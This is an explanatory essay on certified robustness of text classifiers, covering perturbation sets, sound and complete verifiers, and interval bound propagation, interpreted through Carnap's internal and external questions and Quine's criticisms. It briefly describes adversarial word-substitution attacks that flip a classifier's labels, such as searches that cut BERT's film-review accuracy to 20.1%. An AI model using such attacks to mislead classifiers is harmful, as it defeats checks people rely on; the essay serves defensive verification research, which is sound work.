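# Reading robustness certificates through Carnap: truth relative to a perturbation set and the choice of that set

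## What a robustness certificate for text states

A robustness certificate is a proof, or a statistical guarantee with a stated chance of error, that a machine-learning model gives the same output for every altered version of an input in a specified set. Researchers first developed these guarantees for image recognition, where small changes to pixels can make a model misclassify an image, and extended them to text in 2019. For text, the models are mostly classifiers, which assign a piece of text one label from a short fixed list. For example, a classifier might label a film review as positive or negative, or label a chatbot user's question according to whether it asks if a machine is answering. The classifier converts the text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, uses them to compute a score for each label, and outputs the label with the highest score.

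Small changes in wording can easily change the label that such a classifier assigns. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that calls an airline's response to delayed flights "thoughtful". A large language model will probably label it positive, but the label can flip if "polite" replaces "thoughtful", though few human readers would think the writer's opinion had changed. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) tested BERT, a widely used language model from Google, on IMDB film reviews. BERT labelled 91% of them correctly, but only 20.1% when an attack program searched for similar words to swap in that would cause errors.

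### Why testing does not cover the cases

The obvious safeguard is to test the swaps in advance. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, illustrate the problem with three swaps, "best" to "better", "made" to "delivered" and "films" to "movies". Each of the three words has one alternative, so the sentence has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, which is few enough to test them all.

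Now take a sentence of 20 words in which each position has five options, the original word and four substitutes. The choices are independent, so the number of versions is 5 multiplied by itself 20 times:

5²⁰ = 95,367,431,640,625

This one sentence has about 95 trillion permitted versions, and a computer that classified a million a second would need three years to get through them. Film reviews are longer, and Jia and colleagues put the median number of permitted versions of an IMDB review at 10³¹ and the maximum at 10²⁷¹.

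The count is so large because every word may change at once. If an attacker may change at most two of the 20 words, there are only 3,121 versions, and if the limit is three, there are 76,081. A laptop could check all of these, and a complete check would itself be a proof. Ye and colleagues focus on the hardest case, where all the words may change together and enumeration is infeasible.

The usual substitute is to train a classifier on a sample of altered sentences, or to run a program that searches for an alteration that changes the label. Jia and colleagues tested models on film reviews with adversarially chosen substitutions. Ordinary models labeled 8% of the reviews correctly, models trained on sampled alterations 35%, and models trained so that their robustness could be proved 75%. A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness because a better search might succeed.

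### The statement and its three parts

What a certificate asserts fits on one line:

for all x′ in S(x), f(x′) = f(x)

f is the model, x is the original input, and S(x) is the perturbation set, the stated collection of altered versions of x over which the guarantee holds. x′ is any member of S(x). Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) write the goal of certification in almost exactly this form in *S-GBT*, and the older papers differ only in notation. Changing f, x or S(x) produces a different statement that needs its own proof.

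The model in a certificate is a particular function, which may not be the one a buyer has in mind. Ye and colleagues certify a classifier built around BERT, not BERT itself. This classifier makes many random substitutions in the input, runs BERT on each version and outputs the most frequent label. The deployed program can also differ subtly from the function that was verified, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World*. Verification methods treat a network as a function on real numbers with exact arithmetic, whereas the deployed program rounds its results, in an order that can vary with the hardware.

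A certificate applies to a single text, so certifying one review guarantees nothing about another, however similar. The formula requires only that the classifier's output stay constant, so a classifier that called every review positive would satisfy it for every input and every perturbation set. Ye and colleagues rule this out by adding the condition f(x) = y, where y is the correct label.

A model's certified accuracy is the percentage of texts in a test collection that it labels correctly and for which a certificate shows that the label holds over the whole perturbation set. The smoothed version of BERT reached 87.35% on the film reviews. Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% on a Yahoo dataset for their more recent method. For a smaller network, Ye and colleagues report 88.09% ordinary accuracy and 81.16% certified accuracy, so about 7% of the reviews received the correct label without a certificate.

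Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of texts for which the model is right under every perturbation in the set. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, since the attack may have missed a perturbation that causes an error. This holds only if both figures concern the same model and the same perturbation set. A score of 87% over one set cannot be ranked against a score of 90% over another, because a narrower set is easier to certify.

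### Verifiers, soundness and completeness

The program that searches for the proof, or checks it, is the verifier. Its answer, in the scheme that Szász and colleagues use, is "true", "false" or "unknown". Two properties matter:

- A verifier is sound if, whenever it returns "true", the statement is true.
- A verifier is complete if, whenever the statement is true, it returns "true".

Neither soundness nor completeness implies the other. A program that answered "unknown" to every query would be sound but useless, and one that answered "true" to every query would be complete but dangerous. Szász and colleagues give a more realistic example of a complete but unsound program: an attack program that returns "true" whenever it fails to find a label-flipping variant. It never misses a true statement, because when no such variant exists it cannot find one, but it will also approve many false ones.

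Most verifiers for text compute limits on how far the model's scores could move, and they make those limits too wide rather than too narrow. If no scores within the limits would change the label, the label is safe. If some would, the verifier cannot issue a certificate, but the model may still be robust. *FAME* (2026), a paper on formal explanations of neural networks, describes this as a "don't know" state, in which the property holds but the verifier cannot prove it.

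Completeness requires a lot of computation. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) tabulates seventeen methods for certifying text models, and only the paper's own method is complete. It handles networks with around ten thousand parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while the largest model in the table has about a billion. People who rely on certificates can tolerate incompleteness because it only means missing some guarantees they might have had, whereas an unsound method could give them a false one.

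It is easier to prove an algorithm sound on paper than to make a working program sound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen verifiers that ran on the same problems, with ten points for a correct verdict and a penalty of 150 for an incorrect one. Eight of the thirteen have at least one entry in the count of incorrect results. That count also includes cases where a program reported a violation but failed to supply a valid example of it, so it does not measure unsoundness alone. Agate, which its developer describes as an early implementation, has 955 entries. The winner, α,β-CROWN, has one, and verified 3,164 instances. The competition also includes problems whose answers the organisers know beforehand, because verifiers, like other software, have bugs.

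Statistical certificates explicitly relax soundness. Ye and colleagues certify a classifier that depends on random substitutions. Nobody can compute its exact behaviour, so they estimate it from a sample and accept a stated risk, for instance 1%, of wrongly certifying an input. Among the methods of this type that Casadio and colleagues list, the risk runs from 0.1% to 5%. Such a certificate gives weaker assurance than a proof, but it is still a claim about f, x and S(x), with a stated risk of error.

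### Where meaning enters

People want certificates for text because they want a model to treat sentences with the same meaning alike. The formula compares labels and contains no term for meaning. The builder of S(x) writes the rule for which sentences belong to it.

Bouri and colleagues use a geometric rule to choose the permitted substitutions. For each word, they take the vector of numbers that represents it, find a fixed number of its nearest neighbours within a fixed distance, and permit the words those neighbours represent. S(x) is then the set of all sentences produced by keeping each word of x or replacing it with a permitted one. They call the permitted words synonyms and describe the formula as a guarantee that the prediction will stay the same when words are replaced by synonyms. Only this description refers to meaning. Calling the permitted words "neighbours" would make the certificate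 sound much less impressive, but the same proof would work.

Researchers also disagree on how to gloss the set. Ye and colleagues expect all its members to have the same meaning for human readers. Jia and colleagues choose substitutes only so that the altered text is likely to be grammatical and keep its label. They can therefore allow "best" to become "better", which slightly changes the sentence's meaning but leaves a favourable review favourable. Whether a label stays correct also depends on the task. Casadio and colleagues note that a change from "good" to "best", harmless in most film reviews, can alter whether one sentence follows from another, which is what some classifiers have to predict.

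The certificate of Wang and colleagues shows this gap most clearly. Their method uses synonyms to generate its random samples, but its guarantee covers every sentence that differs from the original in at most d words (strictly, d tokens, the word-like units that the model works with). If the method certifies the label "positive" with d = 1 for the earlier sentence about the airline whose response was "thoughtful", it guarantees that the model will still call the sentence positive when "insulting" replaces "thoughtful". The guarantee is mathematically sound, but it describes behavior that nobody wants from a sentiment classifier, and checking the proof would not reveal this problem.

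Some verifiers never handle sentences. safeNLP, a set of problems in the 2026 competition, concerns chatbots that must recognise questions about their identity and queries about medicine. Its designers generated rewordings meant to preserve each sentence's meaning, converted them to vectors, and drew the smallest box around the vectors. The verifier receives a network and that box, given as a lower and an upper limit for each of thirty numbers, and must show that the network gives every point in the box the same label. The rewordings explain why the box lies where it does but are not part of what the verifier proves.

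For images, the perturbation set S(x) conventionally contains all pictures within a certain numerical distance of the original. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) observes that such distances make little sense for natural language, and counts finding the right property to verify among the hardest and least discussed problems in the field. Papers on text certificates devote pages of theorems to proving that a statement about S(x) is true, but often only a paragraph or two to justifying the choice of S(x).

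### Two questions about a certificate

The difference between proving something about a perturbation set and choosing that set resembles a distinction the philosopher Rudolf Carnap drew for language in general. *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (Carnap, 1950) defines a linguistic framework as a system of expressions with rules for forming, testing and accepting statements. Whether there is a prime number greater than a hundred is an internal question, which someone who has adopted the framework of numbers can answer by its rules, in this case by logic alone. Whether numbers exist at all, asked about the framework as a whole, is an external question, and Carnap held that it has no true or false answer. He reinterpreted it as the practical question of whether to adopt the framework, which people settle by a decision, not an assertion. Under the principle of tolerance, which the Stanford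 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tolerance, Metaphysics, and Meta-Ontology* traces to 1932, people are free to make that choice as long as they state their rules clearly.

Carnap's distinction raises two questions about certificates. The first is whether a certificate is true relative to its perturbation set, as a statement about primes is true relative to the rules of arithmetic. The second is whether the choice of set is a practical matter, which the people who rely on the guarantee have to judge by their own purposes. Someone could answer yes to the first and no to the second, holding that the proof is correct but that there is a fact about which sentences mean the same, so a set can be wrong and not merely inconvenient. The comparison itself can also be disputed, since a set of sentences may not be enough like a framework of rules. No one appears to have applied Carnap's distinction to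 robustness certificates, so this reading has to combine work on neural network verification with work on Carnap, which developed separately.

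## Carnap on internal questions, external questions and tolerance

The principle of tolerance grew out of a dispute among mathematicians. Intuitionists accept a proof that a certain kind of number exists only if it provides a way to construct an example. Classical mathematicians also accept indirect proofs, which show that such a number must exist without constructing one. In *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934), Carnap built a formal language for each side and refused to call either the correct one.

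### Languages I and II

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Logical Syntax of Language*, the main restriction in Language I is that a claim that some number has a property must include an upper limit, as in "there is an n below 7 such that...". Anyone can settle this claim by checking the numbers from 0 to 6. Language II contains all of Language I and drops the limit. It can express the theory of real numbers and parts of set theory, but some of its predicates are undecidable, meaning that no mechanical procedure can always tell whether they apply.

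Carnap used "language" in an unusual sense. Languages I and II have axioms and rules of inference as well as a vocabulary and a grammar, so adopting either one means adopting rules about what follows from what.

Carnap argued for keeping both languages because they can do different things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought Language I was a reasonable reconstruction of the intuitionists' mathematics but not the only justifiable form of language. Certain concepts of physics can be reconstructed only in Language II, which can also define derivability in Language I, something Language I is too weak to do. A physicist therefore has reason to prefer Language II, and a mathematician who wants an example behind every existence claim has reason to prefer Language I. Carnap had already seen the same situation in geometry, where Euclidean and non-Euclidean systems exist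 side by side.

Perturbation sets present a similar trade-off. A computer can check every member of the set if only two words of a sentence may change at once. Letting every word change covers far more of what an attacker might do, but a verifier will then often have to answer "unknown". It would be odd to call either set the correct one. The parallel is loose, though, because a computer with enough time could check all of the larger set, but no amount of time would let it decide every case of Language II's undecidable predicates.

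Carnap stated the principle in section 17 of the book: "It is not our business to set up prohibitions, but to arrive at conventions." He also required people to state their rules clearly and to give rules of syntax instead of philosophical arguments. Someone who describes a certificate only as "for synonyms" has not met this condition, because nobody else can work out which sentences the certificate covers. A rule that permits replacing each word with, for example, any of its eight nearest neighbours in a published file of word vectors would meet it, even if some of the eight are strange choices.

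The choice of language still matters under Carnap's principle of tolerance. In the same book he proposed to replace the question of how numbers are really constituted with the questions of how we wish to set up the language and what will follow if we set it up one way or another. People can get the second of these wrong. Carnap later regretted the phrase "linguistic convention" because readers took it to mean an arbitrary choice, like the choice between centimetres and inches (quoted in Torfehnezhad 2016, *In Carnap's Defense*). Choosing a synonym table differs from choosing a unit of length, because a length in inches converts into centimetres with nothing lost, but a certificate over one table does not convert into a certificate over another.

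The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in answering an objection by the logician Kurt Gödel, emphasises that the principle of tolerance is itself a proposal about how to conduct research. Carnap did not present it as a thesis or try to prove it.

### How a new kind of entity enters a language

*Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, published sixteen years later, extended this attitude from logic to questions about what exists. Many empiricists were uneasy about numbers, properties and other abstract entities, which nobody can observe, but physics constantly refers to them. Carnap compared a physicist with such scruples to a man who does many things during the week that conflict with the principles he professes on Sundays. He wanted to show that the scruples were unnecessary.

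His simplest example is the thing language, the everyday way of talking about observable objects and events in space and time. People who use it can ask whether there is a white piece of paper on the desk, or whether King Arthur ever lived, and look for the answer by observation. Philosophers also ask whether the world of things is itself real. Carnap thought that centuries of argument had failed to settle this because the question is badly framed. Being real, in the scientific sense, means having a place within the system of things, so the term can't be meaningfully applied to the system as a whole.

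Building a framework for talking about numbers takes two essential steps. One is to introduce a general term, "number", so that people can say "five is a number". The other is to introduce variables such as n, for which numerals can be substituted, so that they can make general statements such as "there is an n that is prime and greater than a hundred". The question "Are there numbers?" is then easy to answer. Five is a number, so there is an n such that n is a number. Carnap remarked that philosophers who argue at length over the existence of numbers cannot have this question in mind. They mean a question asked before the framework is adopted, and he thought they had never given it a clear content.

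The easy answer is analytic. Ebbs (2019), in *Carnap on Analyticity and Existence*, gives Carnap's definition: a sentence is analytic in a language if it is true there and the semantical rules of that language are enough to establish its truth, without reference to facts outside language. A sentence is synthetic if neither it nor its negation is analytic. Ebbs reconstructs the argument about numbers in two lines. Suppose that the variable m ranges over all numbers and nothing else. Then "m is a number" can be paraphrased as "m = m", and the proof runs:

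five = five

therefore there is an m such that m = m

The same two lines work for physical objects, with the dog's name "Fido" in place of "five". But finding out whether some object barks and weighs 22.6 kilograms requires observation, such as weighing a dog. An internal question may therefore be trivial, difficult but still a matter of logic, or empirical.

The formula for a certificate, "for all x′ in S(x), f(x′) = f(x)", can be fitted to this pattern. "Permitted variant of x" corresponds to the general term "number", and x′ corresponds to the variable n. "Does this review have a permitted variant?" is trivial if the rule allows leaving every word unchanged, because the review then counts as a variant of itself. "Does it have a permitted variant that the model labels differently?" may take a great deal of work to answer, like a question about large primes. Whether adding a general term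 and a variable is enough to make a framework in Carnap's sense is disputable, and depends on what a proof about the set can settle.

### One question with three readings

The passage of Carnap's essay most relevant to certificates is about physics. The thing language has extended objects but no points, so physicists switch to a system of space-time points, each a list of four real numbers, three for place and one for time. Carnap calls this step a decision and then discusses the considerations that bear on it.

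Some considerations in choosing a coordinate system for physics are mathematical. Every measurement yields a rational number, a ratio of two whole numbers, so no experiment could conflict with a physics that used only rational coordinates. But the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 has length √2, which is not rational. Physicists who gave up the real numbers would lose ordinary geometry, and their work would become very complicated. Other considerations come from observation. Experience strongly suggests using three dimensions for space, though it does not force physicists to do so. Carnap says it might be advisable to use four if someone confirmed, beyond reasonable doubt, a story told about spiritualist séances in which a ball moves out of a sealed box.

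He then takes the question "Are there really space-time points?" and finds that it can mean three things:

- Internal reading: does the system contain space-time points? The answer is yes, analytic and trivial.
- Practical reading: shall we introduce these forms into our language? This calls for a decision, which is neither true nor false.
- Factual reading: are our experiences such that these forms will be expedient and fruitful? This has an answer that depends on evidence, but the answer is a matter of degree, so "real or not?" is the wrong way to ask.

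Suppose an engineer's table permits "great", "fine" and "decent" as substitutes for "good", and a colleague asks, "Are these really the synonyms of 'good'?" On the internal reading, the colleague is asking whether these are the words in the table, and can find out by looking. On the practical reading, the question is whether the team should certify its model over these replacements. On the factual reading, it is how well such a certificate would serve the people who want it. That depends on how often writers or attackers make these swaps, whether a favourable review stays favourable when "decent" replaces "good", and how many reviews the verifier can handle with a table of this size. A table may do well on one of these criteria and badly on another.

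The factual reading keeps the decision from being a matter of taste. Carnap says that accepting the thing language is not a cognitive act, but that theoretical knowledge will usually influence it, and that the purpose of the language determines which knowledge is relevant. He grants that the thing language works very efficiently for everyday life, but for him this fact only makes it advisable to accept the language and is not evidence that the world of things is real. In a 1947 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he compares choosing a language for physics to choosing a motor for a freight airplane, and calls both engineering problems. An engineer is free to choose any motor, but some motors would not be able to fly the plane.

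The same applies to the table. If most readers take "decent" as faint praise, that is a good reason to remove the word. It is not evidence that the table is false, because a list of permitted swaps is not an assertion.

The colleague may instead be asking whether English speakers use these words with the same meaning. Carnap did not think this was a matter for decision. *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages* (Carnap, 1955) distinguishes the empirical study of meaning in existing languages from pure semantics, which belongs to symbolic logic. "Do English speakers treat 'decent' and 'good' as synonyms?" is then an internal question of linguistics, even if the answer is untidy.

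This question also passes the test that Carnap used to reject the dispute over numbers. He imagined one philosopher who believes that numbers are real entities and another who denies it, and could think of no evidence that both would accept as relevant. He therefore felt compelled to treat their question as a pseudo-question until they agreed on what would count as evidence. Two engineers who disagree about "decent" can easily agree on that. They can show readers pairs of reviews that differ only in this word and ask whether the writer's opinion has changed.

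Carnap would dismiss only the question of whether the words are synonyms independently of any table and of anyone's use of them. Willems (2024), in *Reconsidering Carnap vs Quine on Individuating Languages*, follows the philosopher Matti Eklund in calling such questions "factual-external" and contrasts them with "pragmatic-external" questions, which propose a framework.

Linguistics cannot determine whether the perturbation set should follow usage. An engineer defending a spam filter may want the set to include misspellings such as "fr33" for "free" because spammers write them, even though nobody regards the two as synonyms. Usage matters more for a film-review classifier. In both cases, the engineer first chooses a purpose and can then use facts to judge how well a given set serves it.

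### Quine's objection

The best-known attack on Carnap's distinction between internal and external questions is still *On Carnap's Views on Ontology* (Quine, 1951). Willard Van Orman Quine, who said he had been Carnap's disciple for six years, wrote it for a seminar meeting on ontology that, according to Ebbs, the two held in Chicago in February 1951. He begins by observing that Carnap's external questions are about everything that some style of variable ranges over, and he calls such questions category questions. "Are there numbers?" is one if the variable n stands for numbers only. "Are there primes above a hundred?" is about only some of the things in that range, and Quine calls it a subclass question.

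Quine objects that a change of notation can turn one kind of question into the other. The author of a chapter on probability may reserve the letters p, q and r for real numbers between 0 and 1, to avoid writing "if x is a real number between 0 and 1, then" in every statement. Nobody would think that the author had adopted a new ontology. In the usual set theories, a single style of variable covers numbers and other classes alike, so "Are there numbers?" has the same status as the question about primes. Quine argues that even Bertrand Russell's theory of types, which sorts entities into levels, can be written with one style of variable. He concludes that Carnap's distinction does not survive "logically irrelevant changes of typography".

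This part of the objection applies directly to certificates. "For all x′ in S(x), f(x′) = f(x)" is shorthand for "for all sentences x′, if x′ is in S(x), then f(x′) = f(x)". The permitted variants are a subclass of the sentences, as the primes are a subclass of the numbers, and the special variable x′ is only a convenience. So the comparison between perturbation sets and frameworks cannot rest on the two steps of introducing a general term and introducing new variables. If choosing a set differs in kind from asserting something, it must do so for some other reason.

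Quine thought Carnap could give up the point about variables and lose nothing he cared about, because he could rely on the distinction between analytic and synthetic statements alone. "There are numbers" would be analytic, given the language, and "there are black swans" would be synthetic. But Quine rejected that distinction too. *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) explains why.

Some analytic sentences are truths of logic, such as "no unmarried man is married". Others, such as "no bachelor is married", become truths of logic when we replace a word with a synonym. So to understand analyticity we have to understand synonymy, and Quine tries several explanations of it.

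Definition usually does not explain synonymy. The lexicographer who defines "bachelor" as "unmarried man" is an empirical scientist reporting a synonymy that people's usage had already established. The one exception is a new sign that someone introduces expressly as an abbreviation, which is synonymous with the longer expression because its inventor made it so. Quine wishes that all synonymy were as easy to understand.

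Quine next considers whether synonyms are words that can replace each other everywhere without making a true statement false. Builders of substitution tables have something close to this in mind, and they run into the same difficulties. "Bachelor" cannot be replaced in "bachelor of arts", and "good" cannot be replaced by "fine" in "gone for good". Quine suggests treating such phrases as single words, which leaves the problem of saying what a word is. A deeper difficulty is that replaceability may be too weak a test of synonymy. If every creature with a heart also has a kidney, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" can replace each other in a simple enough language, though they differ in meaning. A richer language can exclude this case with the word "necessarily", since creatures with hearts do not necessarily have kidneys. But "necessarily", in the sense required, applies only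 to analytic truths, so the explanation relies on the concept it was meant to explain.

Quine argues that the explicit rules of Carnap's artificial languages don't explain analyticity. A rule that lists the "analytic" sentences of a language picks out a class of sentences, which could just as well be called K, and anyone can define further classes, M and N, "for various purposes or for no purpose". The list doesn't explain why K deserves the name "analytic". Putting the rules under the heading "Semantical Rules" doesn't help, because that heading would then need explaining.

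Quine himself draws no sharp boundary between questions of language and questions of fact. He thinks statements meet experience as a body, so when experience conflicts with them, we can choose which to give up. We can keep a statement "come what may" by pleading hallucination or by changing other statements. No statement is immune from revision, and some have proposed giving up the law of excluded middle to simplify quantum mechanics. Whether there are classes seems more a question of convenient language, and whether there are brick houses on Elm Street more a question of fact, but Quine regards this as a difference of degree, which reflects how inclined we are to revise one statement before another. In all such revisions we weigh conservatism and simplicity. He can therefore agree that adopting a framework is a choice of a convenient scheme, provided that Carnap concedes the same about every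 scientific hypothesis.

On this view, accepting a language does not differ in kind from asserting something in it. Applied to certificates, the objection implies that choosing a perturbation set would involve factual claims and that the proof would not be wholly independent of experience.

### A synonym table revised after complaints

Suppose a hotel-booking company uses a classifier to sort guests' reviews into positive and negative. The classifier has robustness certificates over a substitution table in which "fine" may replace "good". Guests complain that they called their room "fine", meaning barely acceptable, and the company counted this as praise. The company then deletes "fine" from the table. Has it adopted a new convention or corrected a mistaken belief?

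Willems explains how Carnap and Quine would each describe such a revision. For Carnap, a language is a body of rules, so changing the rules produces a different language. "'Fine' is a permitted substitute for 'good'" was true by the rules of the old table and is false by the rules of the new one, which the company has chosen to use. For Quine, the language persists and the company has changed its mind about one sentence in it. The company had thought "fine" was close enough to "good", the complaints were evidence against this, and it made the change that caused the least disturbance.

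The deletion is the same in both descriptions, so it doesn't show which is correct. What the company said about its table before the complaints is more informative. If it had announced that the table listed words its guests use interchangeably, the entry for "fine" was a report about the guests, like a lexicographer's. The complaints are then evidence that the report was false, and the company has corrected a belief. If it had announced only that its certificates cover the replacements in the table, the entry was not a report of anything, and the complaints gave the company a reason to offer a different guarantee. If the published rule was "the eight nearest neighbours of each word" and a programming error had let in "fine", which was the ninth, the deletion corrects a mistake about what the rule permits.

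Carnap's one condition, that people state their methods clearly, allows outsiders to tell these cases apart. If a company calls its table "synonyms" without saying whether the word describes its guests' usage or merely names the contents of a file, outsiders can't tell which it means, and the company itself may not know.

Real tables often mix facts about English with decisions by the builder, and on this point Quine's argument is stronger than Carnap's. In the nearest-neighbour rule of Bouri and colleagues, for example, the number of neighbours and the maximum distance are decisions, but the positions of the words come from a model trained on text, and so reflect how people write. Quine describes a similar mixture when he discusses explication, Carnap's term for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. The new definition respects the cases that were already clear and settles others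 by fiat, so two definitions may agree on all the clear cases and differ elsewhere. Someone who tried to mark each entry in a table of ten thousand as a fact or a decision would have to leave many unmarked.

The old certificates are easier to judge. A certificate issued before the deletion proved that the model gives the same label to every variant under the old table, including those that contain "fine". The complaints do not refute it, because they are about the model treating "fine" exactly like "good", as the certificate guaranteed. The guests dispute whether anyone should have wanted that guarantee.

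Nor does the deletion make an old certificate useless, provided that the model itself stays the same. If a label is constant over a set, it is constant over every part of that set, so the old proof covers the shorter table as well. An addition has the opposite effect. In a sentence of 20 words with five options at each position, one more option at a single position creates

5¹⁹ = 19,073,486,328,125

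new versions, about which the old certificate establishes nothing. Anyone who relies on a certificate therefore needs to know which edition of the table it refers to. To speak of one table that the company keeps improving, as Quine's description would suggest, is natural enough in conversation, but in a certificate it would hide the difference between a case that needs a new proof and one that does not.

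### Replies to Quine

Carnap accepted that analytic statements can be given up, and he did not think this counted against his view. In a reply to Quine that Stone (2014) quotes in a course assignment, he distinguishes two responses to a conflict with experience. One is to change the language. The other is to change or add the truth value of an "indeterminate" statement, meaning one whose truth the rules of the language do not fix. Giving up an analytic statement is a response of the first kind. The old table fixed the truth of "'Fine' may replace 'good'", so to reject that statement is to change the table. "Most guests use 'fine' as praise" is indeterminate, and the complaints are ordinary evidence about whether it is true.

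Stone asks students to consider a harder case, in which scientists come to accept an entity they did not recognise before, such as the curvature of space-time. Whether this is a change of language seems to depend on whether the old language could express the denial that the entity exists. It is not obvious that Carnap's two responses cover every possibility here. The synonym table avoids the difficulty, because anyone using the old table could state that "'fine' may not replace 'good'", and that sentence was false by the table's rules.

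Willems treats the dispute between Carnap and Quine as a practical one. They agree that scientists may revise anything, and their descriptions of a revision fit the same events. They disagree about when to count two languages rather than one. Both were pragmatists, so both should accept whichever way of counting proves more useful, and Willems argues that this is Carnap's. That seems right for certificates, whether or not it holds for languages in general, because anyone who relies on a certificate has to know which perturbation set it covers.

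Others have tried to defend Carnap's distinction by making it independent of analyticity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he allowed internal questions to have empirical answers and could conceive of a language with no analytic sentences, although he thought it would be highly impractical. In a 1998 paper, Stephen Yablo proposed to separate internal from external questions by contrasting metaphorical with literal speech. In Torfehnezhad's summary, talk inside a framework can be figurative and commit the speaker to nothing. On this account, Quine would have no grounds to object.

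Yablo's idea also applies to certificates. An engineer who says that a model is "robust to synonyms" may be speaking within a convenient fiction, in which the words in the table count as synonyms, and may know that some of them are not. This fairly describes how people talk in a laboratory. But a customer has no way of knowing that "synonyms" was meant figuratively, and may pay for the model believing that it is robust to actual synonyms.

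Amie Thomasson also defends a view descended from Carnap's, but it is less clear whether she dispenses with analyticity. Willems notes that she sometimes looks for an alternative to it and sometimes seems to embrace it, as when she says that talk of necessity expresses analytic rules of use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that a defender of Carnap can easily avoid the issue. A framework in Carnap's sense includes a set of analytic sentences, so anyone who wants to do without them has to change what "framework" or "analytic" means.

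Scholars disagree about whether Quine read Carnap correctly. Bird (2003), in *Carnap's internal and external questions*, holds that Quine's criticisms leave Carnap's central points untouched. Ebbs defends Quine's reading and concludes that Carnap's treatment of existence, in its most general form, does depend on analyticity, since it requires some sentences to count as analytic by stipulation alone. Morris (2023), in *Carnap and Quine on Ontology and Categories*, argues that Quine was right that Carnap's external questions are all category questions, but wrong that the internal answers to such questions are always trivial and analytic.

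### How much of the distinction certificates need

A Carnapian account of certificates needs a much weaker notion than the one Quine attacked, so it does not have to win the general argument about analyticity. Quine wanted to know what makes a sentence analytic in any language whatever, and found no answer that did not presuppose the notion of analyticity. A certificate needs only a particular, published rule that determines which sentences are in S(x). Quine did not deny that people can specify a class K for their own purposes, only that calling its members analytic explains anything. The builder of a perturbation set can specify it as such a class without calling its members analytic.

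Quine's complaint about headings also has less force here. In his example, only the title above the semantical rules distinguishes them from other true statements. But the verifier, or the program that prepares its input, uses the substitution table to determine which variants the proof must cover, so adding a line to the table means there is more to prove. A sentence about English in the accompanying documentation doesn't affect what must be proved. One can tell the two apart by changing each and running the verifier again.

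The resulting distinction is relative. Torfehnezhad argues that Carnap understood all his distinctions this way, and compares them to east and west, which are definite once people have agreed on a region. A rule settles the sentence "'Fine' may replace 'good'" relative to one edition of one table, but the same sentence may be a poor hypothesis relative to a study of hotel guests.

Quine is still right that the logic and arithmetic used in the proof could in principle be revised. But one or two complaints about "fine" might be enough to change the table, while no number of them would lead anyone to revise arithmetic. Quine would call this a difference of degree, but it is large enough for people to use when deciding what to do about a complaint.

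His objection applies more strongly to a careless use of tolerance. A builder who answers every criticism of a table by saying that it is only a convention, and that conventions are neither true nor false, defends the rule but not the word "synonyms" in a description of it. That word adds a claim about English or the people who use it, and Carnap's tolerance does not extend to such claims. He wrote that whoever makes an internal assertion is obliged to justify it with evidence, and for the word "synonyms" the evidence has to come from readers.

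## What the proof of a certificate settles

A classifier small enough to check by hand shows what a proof of robustness establishes. It gives each word a score, adds the scores, subtracts 1, and labels the text positive if the result is greater than 0.

| Word | Score |
|---|---|
| good | 2.0 |
| excellent | 2.5 |
| admirable | 1.5 |
| decent | 0.6 |
| film | 0 |
| movie | 0.1 |
| picture | −0.3 |

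"Good film" scores 2.0 + 0 − 1 = 1.0, which is positive. Suppose an engineer permits "excellent" and "admirable" in place of "good", and "movie" in place of "film". The perturbation set then has 3 × 2 = 6 phrases. "Admirable film" scores lowest, at 1.5 + 0 − 1 = 0.5, so all six scores are positive and the engineer can issue a certificate.

A colleague prefers a longer table that also permits "decent" and "picture". The set then has 4 × 3 = 12 phrases, and "decent picture" scores 0.6 − 0.3 − 1 = −0.7. The classifier changes its label within this set, so no certificate is possible. Only the three phrases containing "decent" are negative, and adding "picture" alone would have left a minimum of 0.2.

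One engineer can report that the classifier is robust to synonyms and the other that it is not, and both can be right, because they proved results about different sets of phrases. One proved that six phrases all get the same label, and the other that twelve phrases do not all get the same label. Each can check the other's calculation and accept it. Whether all the phrases in a given set get the same label is an internal question in Carnap's sense. Arithmetic answers it, but has no bearing on whether "decent" belongs in the table.

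### Interval bound propagation

Real perturbation sets are too large to check phrase by phrase. Jia and colleagues instead used interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values that each quantity in a model can take. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) uses the same method.

With the shorter table, the first word contributes between 1.5 and 2.5 and the second between 0 and 0.1. Adding the lower limits and subtracting 1 gives 0.5, and doing the same with the upper limits gives 1.6. Every phrase scores between 0.5 and 1.6, so every phrase is positive. With the longer table, the range is −0.7 to 1.6. The work grows with the number of entries in the table, not with the number of phrases. For a sentence of 20 words with five options at each position, the method looks up 100 scores instead of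 checking all 95 trillion possible sentences.

The limits are exact here because each word adds its score independently, so some phrase reaches the minimum. In a neural network, the limits are usually too wide. Jia and colleagues start from word vectors of 300 numbers and, as in safeNLP, draw the smallest box around the vectors of the permitted words. The box also contains many points that don't correspond to any word.

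Suppose that two permitted words have vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the model adds the two coordinates and subtracts 0.5. Both words score 0.5. But the smallest box around them also contains (0, 0), which scores −0.5, so the verifier must return "unknown" even though both words are safe.

Starting from the limits of the box, the method then calculates limits for each layer of the network in turn. To find the lowest possible value of a weighted sum, it uses the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight. For a product of two quantities, the lowest and highest possible values are among the four products of their limits. Jia and colleagues worked out such rules for the operations that language models use, including attention, which gives some words more weight than others.

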